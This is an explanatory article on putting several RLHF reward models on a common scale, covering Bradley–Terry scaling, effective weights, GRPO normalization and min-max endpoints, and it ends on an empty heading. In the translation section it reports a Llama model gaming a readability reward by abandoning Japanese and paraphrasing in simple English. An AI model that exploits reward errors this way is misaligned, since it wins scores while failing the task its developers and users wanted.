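# Putting the outputs of several reward models on a common scale

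## Why two reward models do not share a scale

A reward model is a program, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Developers use these numbers to fine-tune language models in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline, in which developers train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers often need more than one reward model, because they may want answers that are both helpful and harmless, or may want to serve groups of people who disagree about what a good answer looks like. Each objective or group then gets its own reward model, and the developer has to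 combine the scores into one number before training can start.

The trouble is that the numbers have no common unit, and this follows from how developers produce them.

### Fitting scores to choices

Most preference data consist of pairs: a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response an annotator (the person doing the judging) preferred. The standard way to get scores out of such pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden strength p and puts the chance that a beats b at p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Write each strength as e^r, and the formula becomes

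P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two rewards are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either response. A gap of 1 means that the annotator picks the higher-scored response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer minimizes −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. Annotators supply only choices, and the scores are whatever numbers best reproduce those choices.

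The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the predicted choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the added constant can also differ between prompts. For a prompt x and response y, adding any function C(x) to the reward r(x, y) leaves every predicted choice the same. A score of 4 for a medical answer and 1 for a poem is therefore no evidence that the medical answer is better.

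Scores from released reward models vary a lot from prompt to prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) measures how much scores vary across prompts rather than across answers to the same prompt, and calls this the "between-prompt share". It reports a share of 0.57 for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model and 0.26 for human raters on the same data. Some of this variation may be real, since some prompts are easier to answer well, but the Bradley–Terry fit cannot determine how much.

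The arbitrary constant C(x) makes raw scores incomparable across models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to take the minimum or median over several reward models, but noted that these are meaningless if each model has its own C(x). They added a small penalty on the square of r(chosen) + r(rejected), which pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero without changing the gap between them.

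### The unit is one annotator's log-odds

Solve the formula for the gap and it reads

r(a) − r(b) = ln( P(a preferred) / P(b preferred) ),

the logarithm of the odds that this annotator picks a. One unit of reward multiplies those odds by e, about 2.7. That is a fact about choosing behaviour. It need not be a fact about how much the choice matters to the person.

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, both put the gap between two responses at 2 on some true scale of concern. Ana reads carefully and picks the response she prefers 88% of the time. Ben is tired or doesn't know the subject well, and picks the one he prefers 73% of the time. The reward model fitted to Ana's choices gives a gap of 2, while the one fitted to Ben's gives a gap of 1. If Ben is that much noisier throughout, his reward function is half as steep everywhere, even though he cares as much as Ana does.

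A coefficient α inside the sigmoid usually represents how consistently a person chooses: P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(α · (u(a) − u(b))), where u is what the person actually values. Ordinary Bradley–Terry sets α to 1 for everybody. Doubling u and halving α leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the data determine only the product of the two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that α cannot be identified without a calibration reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a calibration method in which researchers give a person a known reward function, ask them to choose according to it, and measure how reliably their choices follow it. This requires an extra round of data collection and assumes that people are as consistent about an assigned goal as about their own.

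Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate a coefficient for each annotator without a calibration round. This works because they assume that all annotators share one reward function, so everyone's choices can be compared and the noisier annotators identified. If each person has a separate reward model, there is no such common reference.

Disagreement within a group also flattens the scores. If seven people in ten prefer a, the fitted gap is ln(7/3), about 0.85, even when all ten are certain. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) criticize Bradley–Terry because it can express a split among annotators only by shrinking the margin. A flat reward may therefore come from careless annotators, a divided group, or people with weak preferences, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

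Fang and colleagues use a Gaussian model that predicts an average reward and a spread for each response. With pairwise data alone, it has a similar problem, because multiplying all the rewards and spreads by the same constant changes no predicted choice. They add a second kind of label, which records whether a response passes a low threshold and whether it passes a high one, and prove that two such thresholds determine both quantities. The distance between the thresholds gives the scores a unit. In their experiments, the thresholds were quantiles of scores from an external reward model or a judge. Two reward models would share a scale only if they used the same thresholds, which for two people means agreeing on what counts as good enough.

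### Mismatch from the training recipe

Even when the annotators are the same and equally consistent, two reward models can have very different score spreads, because the spread also depends on how the developer trained them.

Training length is one cause. Once a reward model ranks the chosen response first in every training pair, widening the score gap in each pair from 2 to 4 still cuts the loss per pair from 0.127 to 0.018. More training therefore inflates the scores without changing the ranking. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for one epoch (a single pass through the data) to avoid overfitting. A team that ran several passes would probably get larger scores.

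Regularization, by contrast, narrows the range of scores. Label smoothing, for example, might treat each recorded choice as 90% certain instead of 100%. The loss is then smallest when the chosen response scores ln 9, about 2.2, above the rejected one, so training does not push the scores further apart. The smoothing constant therefore caps the range of the scores, though few people would think of it as a measure of preference strength. *GRAM* (2025) derives its own version of label smoothing as a Bradley–Terry model with an added regularization term.

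Two reward models can also differ because they were trained on comparisons of different responses, even if the same people made the comparisons. Real preferences do not always fit Bradley–Terry (people sometimes prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a). *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when they don't, the best-fitting rewards depend on the distribution of responses in the comparisons.

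Some reward models are trained on ratings of single responses instead of comparisons between pairs. A developer can ask humans to rate responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness or coherence and train the model to predict the rating. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared this approach with Bradley–Terry training and found that the two performed about equally well on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better response above the worse one. The best rating-based model got 93.0 and the best Bradley–Terry model got 92.7. These similar results don't justify adding the two models' rewards together, because RewardBench measures only order. Two models can get the same result on it even if one's rewards are spread ten times as widely as the other's.

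Binary checks are the other common case, and in 2026 developers often mix them with preference scores. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a Bradley–Terry preference reward with a checklist of 0-or-1 items for whether a generated image matches the request, and reports that the weight in a plain weighted sum is "extremely hard to tune". *Two is better than one* (2026) uses one reward that lies between 0 and 1 and another whose scale depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. Ratings and binary checks do have a fixed zero. As Eisenstein and colleagues observe, models trained on labels for single responses do not have the floating constant. But zero means something different on a checklist than on a helpfulness rating, and so does one point.

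### From several scores to one policy

The simplest way to combine K reward models is a weighted sum,

R(x, y) = w1·r1(x, y) + ... + wK·rK(x, y),

with weights that add to one. Training then changes the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Maximizing R alone would drive the policy towards whatever odd responses exploit errors in the reward models, so developers also penalize it for straying from the reference policy, the model as it stood before reward training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(policy / reference policy) over the responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two coincide.

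This problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, the marginal gain from putting more probability on response y is R(x, y) − β·ln(policy(y) / reference(y)), minus a constant. At the optimum that gain must be equal for all responses, since otherwise shifting probability from one to another would help. Rearranging gives

policy(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) × exp( (w1·r1(x, y) + ... + wK·rK(x, y)) / β ).

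If R is a weighted sum of rewards, the ratio of the probabilities of two responses a and b changes by a factor of exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β). The prompt constants C(x) cancel in the subtraction, but the scales do not. In the example of Ana and Ben, suppose Ben now prefers b as strongly as Ana prefers a, and the gap between a and b is +2 in her model and −1 in his. With weights of one half each and β = 1, the exponent is 0.5, so the odds of a over b rise by a factor of about 1.65, although equally strong, opposite preferences should cancel out. Ana's effective weight (her nominal weight times the spread of her scores) is twice Ben's.

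Log-odds are a strange measure of value even with one reward model. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two responses that beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. A human would hardly notice the difference, but with β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by ten.

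A scale mismatch between reward models changes which policy a given set of weights picks from the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one reward without losing on another. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) traced such a front for a summarizing model, using one reward model for completeness and one for factuality, by retraining the summarizing model under different weightings. Changing the units of a reward does not move the front, because whether policy A beats policy B on factuality does not depend on the units of factuality. A mismatch by itself also leaves the optimum on the front, provided closeness to the reference policy counts as one more objective. But a developer who sets the weights to 50/50 gets a policy that is efficient for a different split.

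There are far too many possible responses to compute the optimum directly, so training approaches it by sampling. A widespread method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the current policy produces a group of responses, and the reward models score them. Each response's advantage is its combined score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's spread. If four responses have combined scores of 1, 2, 2 and 5, the average is 2.5, so the last response has an advantage of +2.5 before any division and the others have negative advantages. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. *ReCal* (2026) writes out the usual objective, which multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1. Clipping removes the incentive to move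 far in one update. Subtracting the group average also removes C(x), but the reward models' relative scale still affects the result because their scores are summed before the advantage is computed.

### Objectives and people

Everything so far applies equally to a reward model for helpfulness and a reward model for Ben, because the formulas don't distinguish qualities from people. Wang and colleagues combine a reward model for helpfulness with one for harmlessness. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) treats values as separate objectives and a user's preferences as the weights over them, so all the rewards are part of one person's trade-off. Other researchers fit a reward function to each demographic group or each user.

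"Equal weight" means something different in the two cases. When a developer combines helpfulness and brevity, a 50/50 weighting has no special standing. If the answers come out too terse, the developer can lower the weight on brevity and train again, which also corrects for any scale error but takes extra training runs. When the reward models represent two people, a developer who chooses 50/50 is promising that neither person counts for more than the other. Reading the outputs won't show whether the developer has kept that promise, since Ana may well think they favor Ben while Ben thinks they favor Ana. Checking it requires a rule for comparing one person's gain with another's, which is a subject of welfare theory.

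Pooling everyone's choices into a single reward model does not avoid the problem of comparing people's scales. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two types of user. Seventy per cent of users prefer option 1 to the alternative by 1 unit, and thirty per cent prefer the alternative by M units. With M = 10, the average utility of option 1 is −2.3, but the pooled Bradley–Terry fit gives it a reward of about +0.05, which stays positive however large M becomes because the fit discounts strong preferences. The example assumes that all users have the same noise in their choices, so that a large log-odds gap means a strong preference, but pairwise data cannot confirm this.

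The two cases differ most in how noisy or contrary annotators should be treated. The method of Hosseini and colleagues shrinks the coefficient of an annotator whose choices look random, and gives a negative one to an annotator who systematically opposes the shared reward, so that the reverse of each choice serves as evidence. This makes sense in the simulated control tasks they tested it on, where there is one intended behaviour and an annotator can be wrong about it. If the same rule were applied to people who want different things from a chatbot, a minority with steady, opposite tastes would get the negative coefficient, and its choices would count in favour of what the majority wants.

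## What a raw weighted sum does: the model with the widest scores dominates

A developer who asks for a 50/50 split and gets a different one can calculate which split she got. For one prompt, take the scores that reward model k gives to the candidate responses, and write each score as

r_k = mean_k + σ_k · z_k.

Here mean_k is the model's average score for that prompt, and σ_k is the standard deviation of its scores (roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average). The last term, z_k, is the number of standard deviations by which a particular response lies above or below the average. Put this into the weighted sum and sort the terms:

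R = (w1·mean_1 + ... + wK·mean_K) + w1·σ_1·z_1 + ... + wK·σ_K·z_K.

The bracket has the same value for every response to the prompt, so it cancels just as C(x) did. Each z_k has a standard deviation of 1, so the effective weight of reward model k is w_k·σ_k, the number multiplying z_k.

Suppose a helpfulness model's scores have a standard deviation of 5, a brevity model's have a standard deviation of 1, and the developer gives each a nominal weight of one half. The effective weights are 2.5 and 0.5, so helpfulness has 83% of the influence and brevity 17%. A response one standard deviation better on helpfulness beats one four standard deviations better on brevity. In the exact solution for the policy, with β = 1, one standard deviation of helpfulness multiplies a response's odds by about 12, and one of brevity multiplies them by about 1.65. To get an even split, the developer would have to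 set the weights to 1/6 for helpfulness and 5/6 for brevity.

A reward model's average score for each prompt cancels out when responses to the same prompt are compared, so a model whose scores vary mainly from prompt to prompt can have a wide overall spread and still have little effective weight.

GRPO's last step divides the whole sum by the group's spread, which is a single number, so the widest reward still dominates. In the example, a response that is one standard deviation above average on brevity and average on helpfulness gets an advantage of about 0.2, while the reverse case gets 0.98. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses and three rewards in which one wide reward accounts for 91.1% of the variance of the total. It replaces the divisor with one computed from correlations, which changes how far the policy moves on each prompt but keeps the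 rewards in the same proportions.

Exam designers met the same problem decades earlier. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace the term "effective weight" to papers by Stanley and Wang from 1968 and 1970, where it means the covariance between a component's weighted score and the total, divided by the variance of the total. By that definition, the helpfulness model has an effective weight of 96% and the brevity model 4%, because variance depends on the square of the spread. The developer can use the 83/17 split to work out how much brevity has to improve to make up for a loss of helpfulness, and the 96/4 split to see how much of the variation in the total comes from each model.

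Much of the spread in a reward model's scores can also be noise, because σ_k includes any random variation in the scores. *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2016) describes an invented exam with 100 multiple-choice questions and four written ones. The multiple-choice part makes up 60% of the score range and accounts for 58% of the variance in what students really know, but only 32% of the random error. The four written questions contribute the other 68%.

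### Rewards that rise and fall together

The derivation so far treats each reward separately, but rewards are usually correlated. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out what happens then. Their first theorem gives the correlation between reward i and the advantage A that GRPO computes from the sum, assuming a very large group of responses:

corr(r_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ · σ_i).

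Here σ is the standard deviation of the summed reward, and X_i is the sum of the covariances between reward i and all the others. Any nominal weights are already multiplied into the rewards. The covariance of r_i with the sum is its variance, σ_i², plus its covariances with the other rewards, X_i. Dividing by σ_i and σ gives the correlation. If the rewards are uncorrelated, X_i is zero and the correlation is σ_i / σ. For two rewards with standard deviations of 5 and 1, that gives 0.98 and 0.20.

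Now let the two rewards have a correlation of ρ. The wide reward's correlation with the advantage stays at about 0.98 or higher for every ρ. The narrow reward's correlation is (1 + 5ρ) / √(26 + 10ρ), which changes a great deal:

| Correlation between the two rewards | Narrow reward's correlation with the advantage |
|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.20 |
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.33 |

When the rewards agree, the narrow one improves along with the wide one, and the developer may never notice the mismatch. When their correlation ρ falls below −0.2, responses that score well on the narrow reward tend to get negative advantages, so training lowers a score the developer wanted to raise. The threshold is minus the narrow spread divided by the wide one. With two rewards of equal spread, the threshold is −1, and a correlation can't fall below −1, so the reversal can't happen.

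Ichihara and colleagues propose dividing each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding. Their second theorem gives the correlation between reward i and the resulting sum as (1 + Z_i) / √(K + Y), where K is the number of rewards, Z_i is the sum of reward i's correlations with the other rewards, and Y is the sum of all the Z's. With two rewards, both have the same correlation with the sum. Ichihara and colleagues also prove that multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves the advantages computed this way unchanged, whereas rescaling a reward can reverse which of two responses scores higher under a raw sum.

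With three or more rewards, equal spreads no longer guarantee equal influence. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, all with the same spread and weight. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with both, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for teaching and administration each, but 0.23 for publications. Two reward models that measure nearly the same thing therefore have extra influence on the total, even on a common scale.

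### Fine-tuning on a raw sum

Ichihara and colleagues first tested the effect on a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of 50 options and receives a noisy payoff. Three rewards measure each option's hidden quality with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second also has a tenth of the first subtracted from it. The researchers trained a small neural network to choose the options, using eight samples per update, 5,000 steps and five random seeds. GRPO on the raw sum learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while the version that normalizes each reward improved all three.

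This is a mild test because all three rewards favor the same option on average, so the wide reward does not pull the program towards a bad target. But its noise hides the information in the other two. When the program tries all the options about equally often, the formulas imply that an option's quality accounts for about 9% of the variance of the raw sum and about 84% of the variance of the normalized sum. A raw sum can therefore be a poor guide even when all the reward models favor the same option on average.

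The translation experiments are closer to real use. The researchers trained three language models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They used BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference, and jReadability, a formula that scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. As an independent check, GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

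| Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO on the raw sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Same, without dividing by the group's spread | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| Each reward normalized, then summed | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Readability rose by 0.23 and translation quality fell. The trained Llama model had learned to score well by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped writing Japanese. In one example, it paraphrased the English source in simpler English and scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT.

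The spreads fit this explanation. On the test set, the standard deviation of Llama's readability scores was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of its BLEURT scores, depending on the type of text. These figures come from comparing different sentences, so they are only a rough guide to the spread within a group. The two rewards were also negatively correlated during training with normalization, which allows a raw sum to push the narrower reward down.

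The raw sum hurt the other two models less. GRPO on the raw sum lowered BLEURT from 0.66 to 0.62 for Sarashina, a Japanese model, and from 0.67 to 0.65 for Qwen. The judge still preferred the trained models' translations to the untrained models' in 66.0% and 53.0% of comparisons, perhaps because a reader who asks for simple Japanese will accept some loss of accuracy. The normalized version did better, at 76.8% and 88.8%.

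The damage from a raw sum also depends on whether the policy can exploit the dominant reward. In a parallel experiment on translation into Chinese, GRPO on the raw sum raised Llama's share of non-Chinese outputs from 14.7% to 68.7%, while GRPO with normalization lowered it to 5.6%. Adding a large penalty for non-Chinese text to the readability reward cut the raw-sum figure to 1.2%. The raw-sum model then had a 71.5% win rate against the untrained model, compared with 74.0% for the normalized version. Fixing the reward closed most of the gap even though the readability reward still had the wider spread, so the mismatch did most of its harm by giving a flawed reward model too much influence.

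The one-sided result also disappeared when the researchers estimated each reward's mean and spread once, on older data, and kept them fixed throughout training. This suggests that the relative scale was the problem and that recomputing the mean and spread for every group was not essential. The effect was smaller with larger models. With the raw sum, Qwen2.5-7B gained readability without losing any BLEURT, and Llama-3-8B lost 0.02.

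Ichihara and colleagues' instruction-following experiment shows what equal influence means when two rewards conflict. One reward model tended to prefer longer answers, and the other reward was highest for answers close to a reference length. Training Llama on the raw sum raised the first reward from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.37. With normalization, they ended at 5.28 and 0.42, almost unchanged. The researchers regard this as the right outcome because both rewards matter and they oppose each other. One could also say that the training achieved nothing, and no independent judge scored the answers for this task. If the two rewards stood for two people with opposite wishes, a policy that barely changes would at least treat them equally.

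*ProMORNA* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that designs mRNA molecules and trains on five metrics. In one run, the researchers kept the nominal weights but replaced the normalized rewards with a plain weighted sum. Predicted stability and predicted efficiency of protein production dominated early in training. Those two metrics improved and the other three got worse. The run also dropped the mechanisms the researchers had added to stabilize training, so normalization may not explain the whole difference.

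A raw sum does not always cause trouble. Hu and colleagues trained code-writing models of four sizes on seven rewards, and compared GRPO on the raw sum with the method of *GDPO* (2026), which normalizes each reward before adding. They then measured the percentage of programs that passed all tests, averaged over four benchmarks:

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | Raw sum | Each reward normalized |
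|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 |

Only the largest model shows a difference of more than a fifth of a point. Every reward in this experiment lay between 0 and 1, which limits its standard deviation to about 0.5, and the researchers had set the nominal weights by hand. Most of the rewards also rise together, since a program has to compile before it can pass a test. A raw sum is therefore less risky for a developer whose rewards are all bounded checks than for one who adds up unbounded preference scores.

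Nominal and effective weights can differ even here. The reward for passing every test has the largest nominal weight, 0.60, but if all the sampled programs for a problem fail, it has no spread and contributes nothing to the update for that problem. The effective weight changes from prompt to prompt and as the policy improves.

### Choosing among candidates at generation time

The same arithmetic applies when a developer uses reward models to choose among a language model's possible continuations without changing the model itself. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. At each step of a response, a small language model proposes seven candidates. Three scorers, one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, rate every candidate, and the system normalizes each scorer's ratings across the seven. It also compares the candidates in a pairwise tournament,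 adds the result to the weighted scores, and selects a candidate with some randomness.

They prove the result derived above for this setting, and show that normalization makes a scorer's influence equal to its nominal weight without changing which trade-offs the weights can reach.

To test this, Karmakar and colleagues switched normalization off and generated responses to 60 prompts under seven weight settings. A language model judge scored the responses for quality, safety and honesty from 0 to 1. The scorers' median spreads were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty, which they give as a ratio of 6.4 : 4.5 : 1. From this they predict that, under equal weights, the scorers will have 52.2%, 39.0% and 8.9% of the influence. The printed spreads give 53.8%, 37.6% and 8.6%. Rounding doesn't fully explain the difference, but the difference is too small to matter.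 On either set of figures, the honesty scorer has under a tenth of the influence instead of a third.

The results seem to match the prediction. Without normalization, honesty fell from 0.660 to 0.414 and quality from 0.792 to 0.596, while safety barely changed (0.963 to 0.971). Karmakar and colleagues interpret this as the order the effective weights predict, in which the scorer with the least influence loses the most.

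The detailed results give reason to doubt that reading. Three of the seven settings put all the weight on one of the three scorers, so a mismatch between scorers can't matter there. Yet quality and honesty were about as poor in those settings as in the mixed ones. With all the weight on honesty, the honesty score was 0.649 with normalization (on the full set of 120 prompts) and 0.396 without it. Safety may have held up because the model already scored 0.975 without any scorers, which left little room to move.

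A different mismatch probably caused most of the damage. Switching normalization off everywhere also left the tournament ratings on their original scale, which made the tournament term 524 times as large as the scorers' term. The two had been roughly equal before. As a result, the three scorers together had almost no effect on the final choice. The widest term in the raw sum still dominated, but it was the tournament term rather than the harmlessness scorer. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not separate the two roles of normalization.

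They also measured whether giving an objective more weight raised its score. The rank correlation between requested weight and achieved score was +0.21 with normalization and −0.01 without. Both correlations are based on 21 data points, and neither differs significantly from zero (p = 0.36 and 0.97). For honesty alone, the correlation was slightly higher without normalization (0.51 vs. 0.47), although a scorer with under a tenth of the influence should have had less effect.

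Even +0.21 is weak for a system meant to make each scorer's influence match its weight. With normalization on, putting all the weight on harmlessness produced a higher honesty score (0.680) than putting all of it on honesty (0.649). Karmakar and colleagues suggest that once all three scorers contribute, changing the weights can move the results only within a small region. Normalization makes a scorer's influence over the choice among seven candidates match its weight, but if those candidates hardly differ in honesty, that influence won't make the final response much more honest.

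## Min-max normalization and the problem of finding the endpoints

Min-max normalization puts every reward model on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer finds the lowest and highest scores that the model gives in a comparison set (a chosen collection of responses) and replaces each score r with

m(r) = (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The worst response in the set gets 0 and the best gets 1. A response from outside the set can score below 0 or above 1 unless the developer clips the score.

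Min-max normalization cancels affine changes to a model's scores. If someone multiplies all the scores by 10 and adds 3, the numerator and the denominator both grow tenfold and the 3 drops out. In the example of Ana and Ben, their reward models put the gap between responses a and b at +2 and −1. After min-max over the two responses, Ana's model gives response a 1 and response b 0, and Ben's gives the reverse. With equal weights the two responses tie, and they would tie even if Ben really did care half as much as Ana. The method assumes that each person's range counts equally, which welfare theorists debate under the name of range normalization.

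Rewards with equal ranges can still have unequal influence. Dividing a reward by its range makes its effective weight w·σ / (highest − lowest), and the ratio of standard deviation to range depends on how the scores are distributed. The ratio is 0.5 for a pass-or-fail check that half the responses pass, and 0.29 for scores spread evenly between the endpoints. If a developer gives each of these two rewards a nominal weight of one half, the check has about 63% of the influence.

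The formula also needs a lowest and a highest score, and developers get these two numbers in several ways.

### Extremes of a dataset

The most direct way to find the endpoints is to score a large fixed collection of responses and take the lowest and highest scores. A single unusual response can then set the scale for all the others. Suppose a helpfulness model gives six responses the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 25. Min-max normalization maps the last score to 1 and the other five to values between 0 and 0.17. Without the outlier, those five would have covered the whole range from 0 to 1, so helpfulness has a sixth of the influence it would otherwise have had over the choice among them.

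A common remedy is to use the 5th and 95th percentiles as endpoints and clip scores outside them. This works well with thousands of responses, since one odd score hardly moves a percentile. With six it hardly helps, because the usual interpolation puts the 95th percentile of the example at 20. Clipping also gives the top 5% of responses the same score, so the reward doesn't distinguish an excellent response from a very good one. As training improves the policy, more of its responses score above the upper endpoint, and the reward gradually stops guiding it.

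Trimming doesn't fix another weakness of dataset extremes. They come from responses to many different prompts, so the range includes differences between prompts, which don't affect the policy. Suppose two reward models have the same range and overall spread, but differences between prompts account for 60% of the variance in the first and 20% in the second. Within a single prompt, the standard deviation of the first model's scores is about 30% smaller than the second's. Its effective weight is therefore also about 30% smaller, even though min-max normalization gave both models the same endpoints.

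### Extremes within a sampled group

Group-wise normalization avoids the problem by taking the lowest and highest scores among the responses sampled for one prompt. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), by an e-commerce team at ByteDance, applies this method in a system that chooses an ordered list of items to show a shopper. For each request during training, the policy samples 32 lists. Reward models score every list for clicks, orders, sales value and likely repeat purchases, and the system min-max normalizes the scores for each objective across the 32 lists.

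If all 32 lists get the same score on one objective, the formula gives 0/0. To avoid this, the team adds 10⁻⁸ to the denominator. It also raises any normalized score below 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁴, partly because it multiplies the objectives' scores together, and a single zero would make the whole product zero. Every list then gets 10⁻⁴ on the tied objective, so that objective doesn't affect which list the policy learns to favor.

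The small constant protects only against exact ties. If the 32 scores differ by a millionth, perhaps through noise alone, the best list still gets 0.99 and the worst gets the floor. So an objective that barely distinguishes the lists has as much influence as any other, though one that gives them all the same score has none. A larger constant such as 0.01 would shrink these tiny differences to almost nothing, but it is in the units of the raw score, so the result would then depend on the scale of the scores.

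The team also applies an exponential to the raw click, order and sales scores before normalizing them. The exponential is not affine, so min-max normalization cannot undo it. Raw scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would normalize to 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. After the exponential, they normalize to 0, 0.09, 0.33 and 1, which favors the top list far more strongly.

The number of samples matters as well, because the extremes move apart as the group grows. For scores drawn from a normal distribution, the expected distance from lowest to highest is 2.3 standard deviations with 5 samples and 5.0 with 100. If every reward had the same distribution, this would shrink them all equally and leave their proportions alone. For other distributions the range grows at a different rate. The table gives the expected range, in standard deviations, for evenly spread scores, normal scores and scores from a Laplace distribution,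 which has heavier tails (very high and very low scores are more common):

| Responses sampled | Evenly spread | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |

If a developer gives equal nominal weights to a uniformly distributed reward and a Laplace-distributed one, the Laplace reward's share of the influence, calculated from the expected ranges, is about 51% with 5 responses per prompt, 47% with 10 and 35% with 100. Sampling more responses to estimate each advantage better therefore also changes the trade-off between the rewards, even though the weights stay the same.

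### Scores that trained policies reach

The endpoints could also come from policies instead of individual responses. The average score of a policy trained on one reward alone shows how much of that reward a policy can get. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) uses half of this idea. It trains simulated agents on small grids to follow norms, such as helping people, that experts have demonstrated. For each expert, an algorithm learns a reward function together with a policy that imitates the demonstrations. *MORAL* then divides each reward function by the absolute value of the average total reward its imitation policy collects. The imitation policies are already trained, so the scaling takes almost no extra computation.

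They scale the rewards for a different reason than the one given so far, because they don't set the weights by hand. They show an expert two runs of the agent, ask which is better, and use a Bradley–Terry model to update a probability distribution over the weights. Suppose the first run is better by 1 on one reward and worse by 1 on another. Someone who cares only about the first reward would choose that run 73% of the time, and someone who cares only about the second would choose it 27% of the time, so one answer shifts the distribution moderately. If the gaps were 100 instead of 1, one answer would almost completely rule out one of these two weightings. Scaling the rewards keeps one answer from having so much effect.

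This method divides by the imitation policy's total reward without subtracting anything, so it is not quite min-max. Multiplying a reward function by a constant doesn't affect the scaled values, but adding a constant does. Suppose the imitation policy collects a total of 10 over 50 steps. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the total to 60 (ignoring the discount on later steps), which shrinks the scaled differences between runs to a sixth of their size. A total close to zero would inflate them instead. The method can partly correct for a poor scale because it learns the weights from the expert's choices, but a developer who sets the weights in advance doesn't get this correction.

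Full min-max needs a lower endpoint too. Some older methods required the developer to supply both, as a "utopia" point that is good on every objective and an "anti-utopia" point that is bad on every objective. In *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanazawa and Gupta (2023) report that one such method was highly sensitive to these choices and needed careful manual tuning. Their method needs no reference points. It runs the policy many times with different random inputs and normalizes the total rewards across those runs.

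Sometimes only one endpoint is known. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, score a policy on each objective by the average log-probability it gives to the responses in a dataset, weighted by their rewards. The rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a log-probability cannot exceed 0, so the upper endpoint is 0, but there is no lower limit. They use −z as the lower endpoint, where z is a constant they choose, and give anything below it a normalized score of 0. Policies that score −100 and −120 get 0.5 and 0.4 with z = 200, but 0.90 and 0.88 with z = 1,000. The gap between two policies therefore depends on z, which Mukherjee and colleagues leave as a parameter to tune.

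When an endpoint comes from a trained policy, the policy may also have reached that score by exploiting errors in the reward model. In the translation experiment described earlier, a response in simplified English scored 0.99 for Japanese readability. Using that score as the upper endpoint would make good Japanese translations look mediocre on readability and compress the differences between them.

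*OneTrans-GSR* gives some evidence of how far a learned score can drift from the result it is meant to predict. The team trained one policy against a single reward model and another against three, with a small penalty where the three disagreed. According to reward-model scores, the first policy improved sales value by 33.7% over the existing system's lists and the second by 28.7%. In tests on real users, the first raised sales per user by 1.41% and the second by 2.63%. This reversal doesn't prove that the first policy exploited reward-model errors, because the two measures are different quantities and the two setups differ in more than the penalty. It is still a reason not to treat the highest score that training can reach as the best possible outcome.

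### From preference weights to target scores

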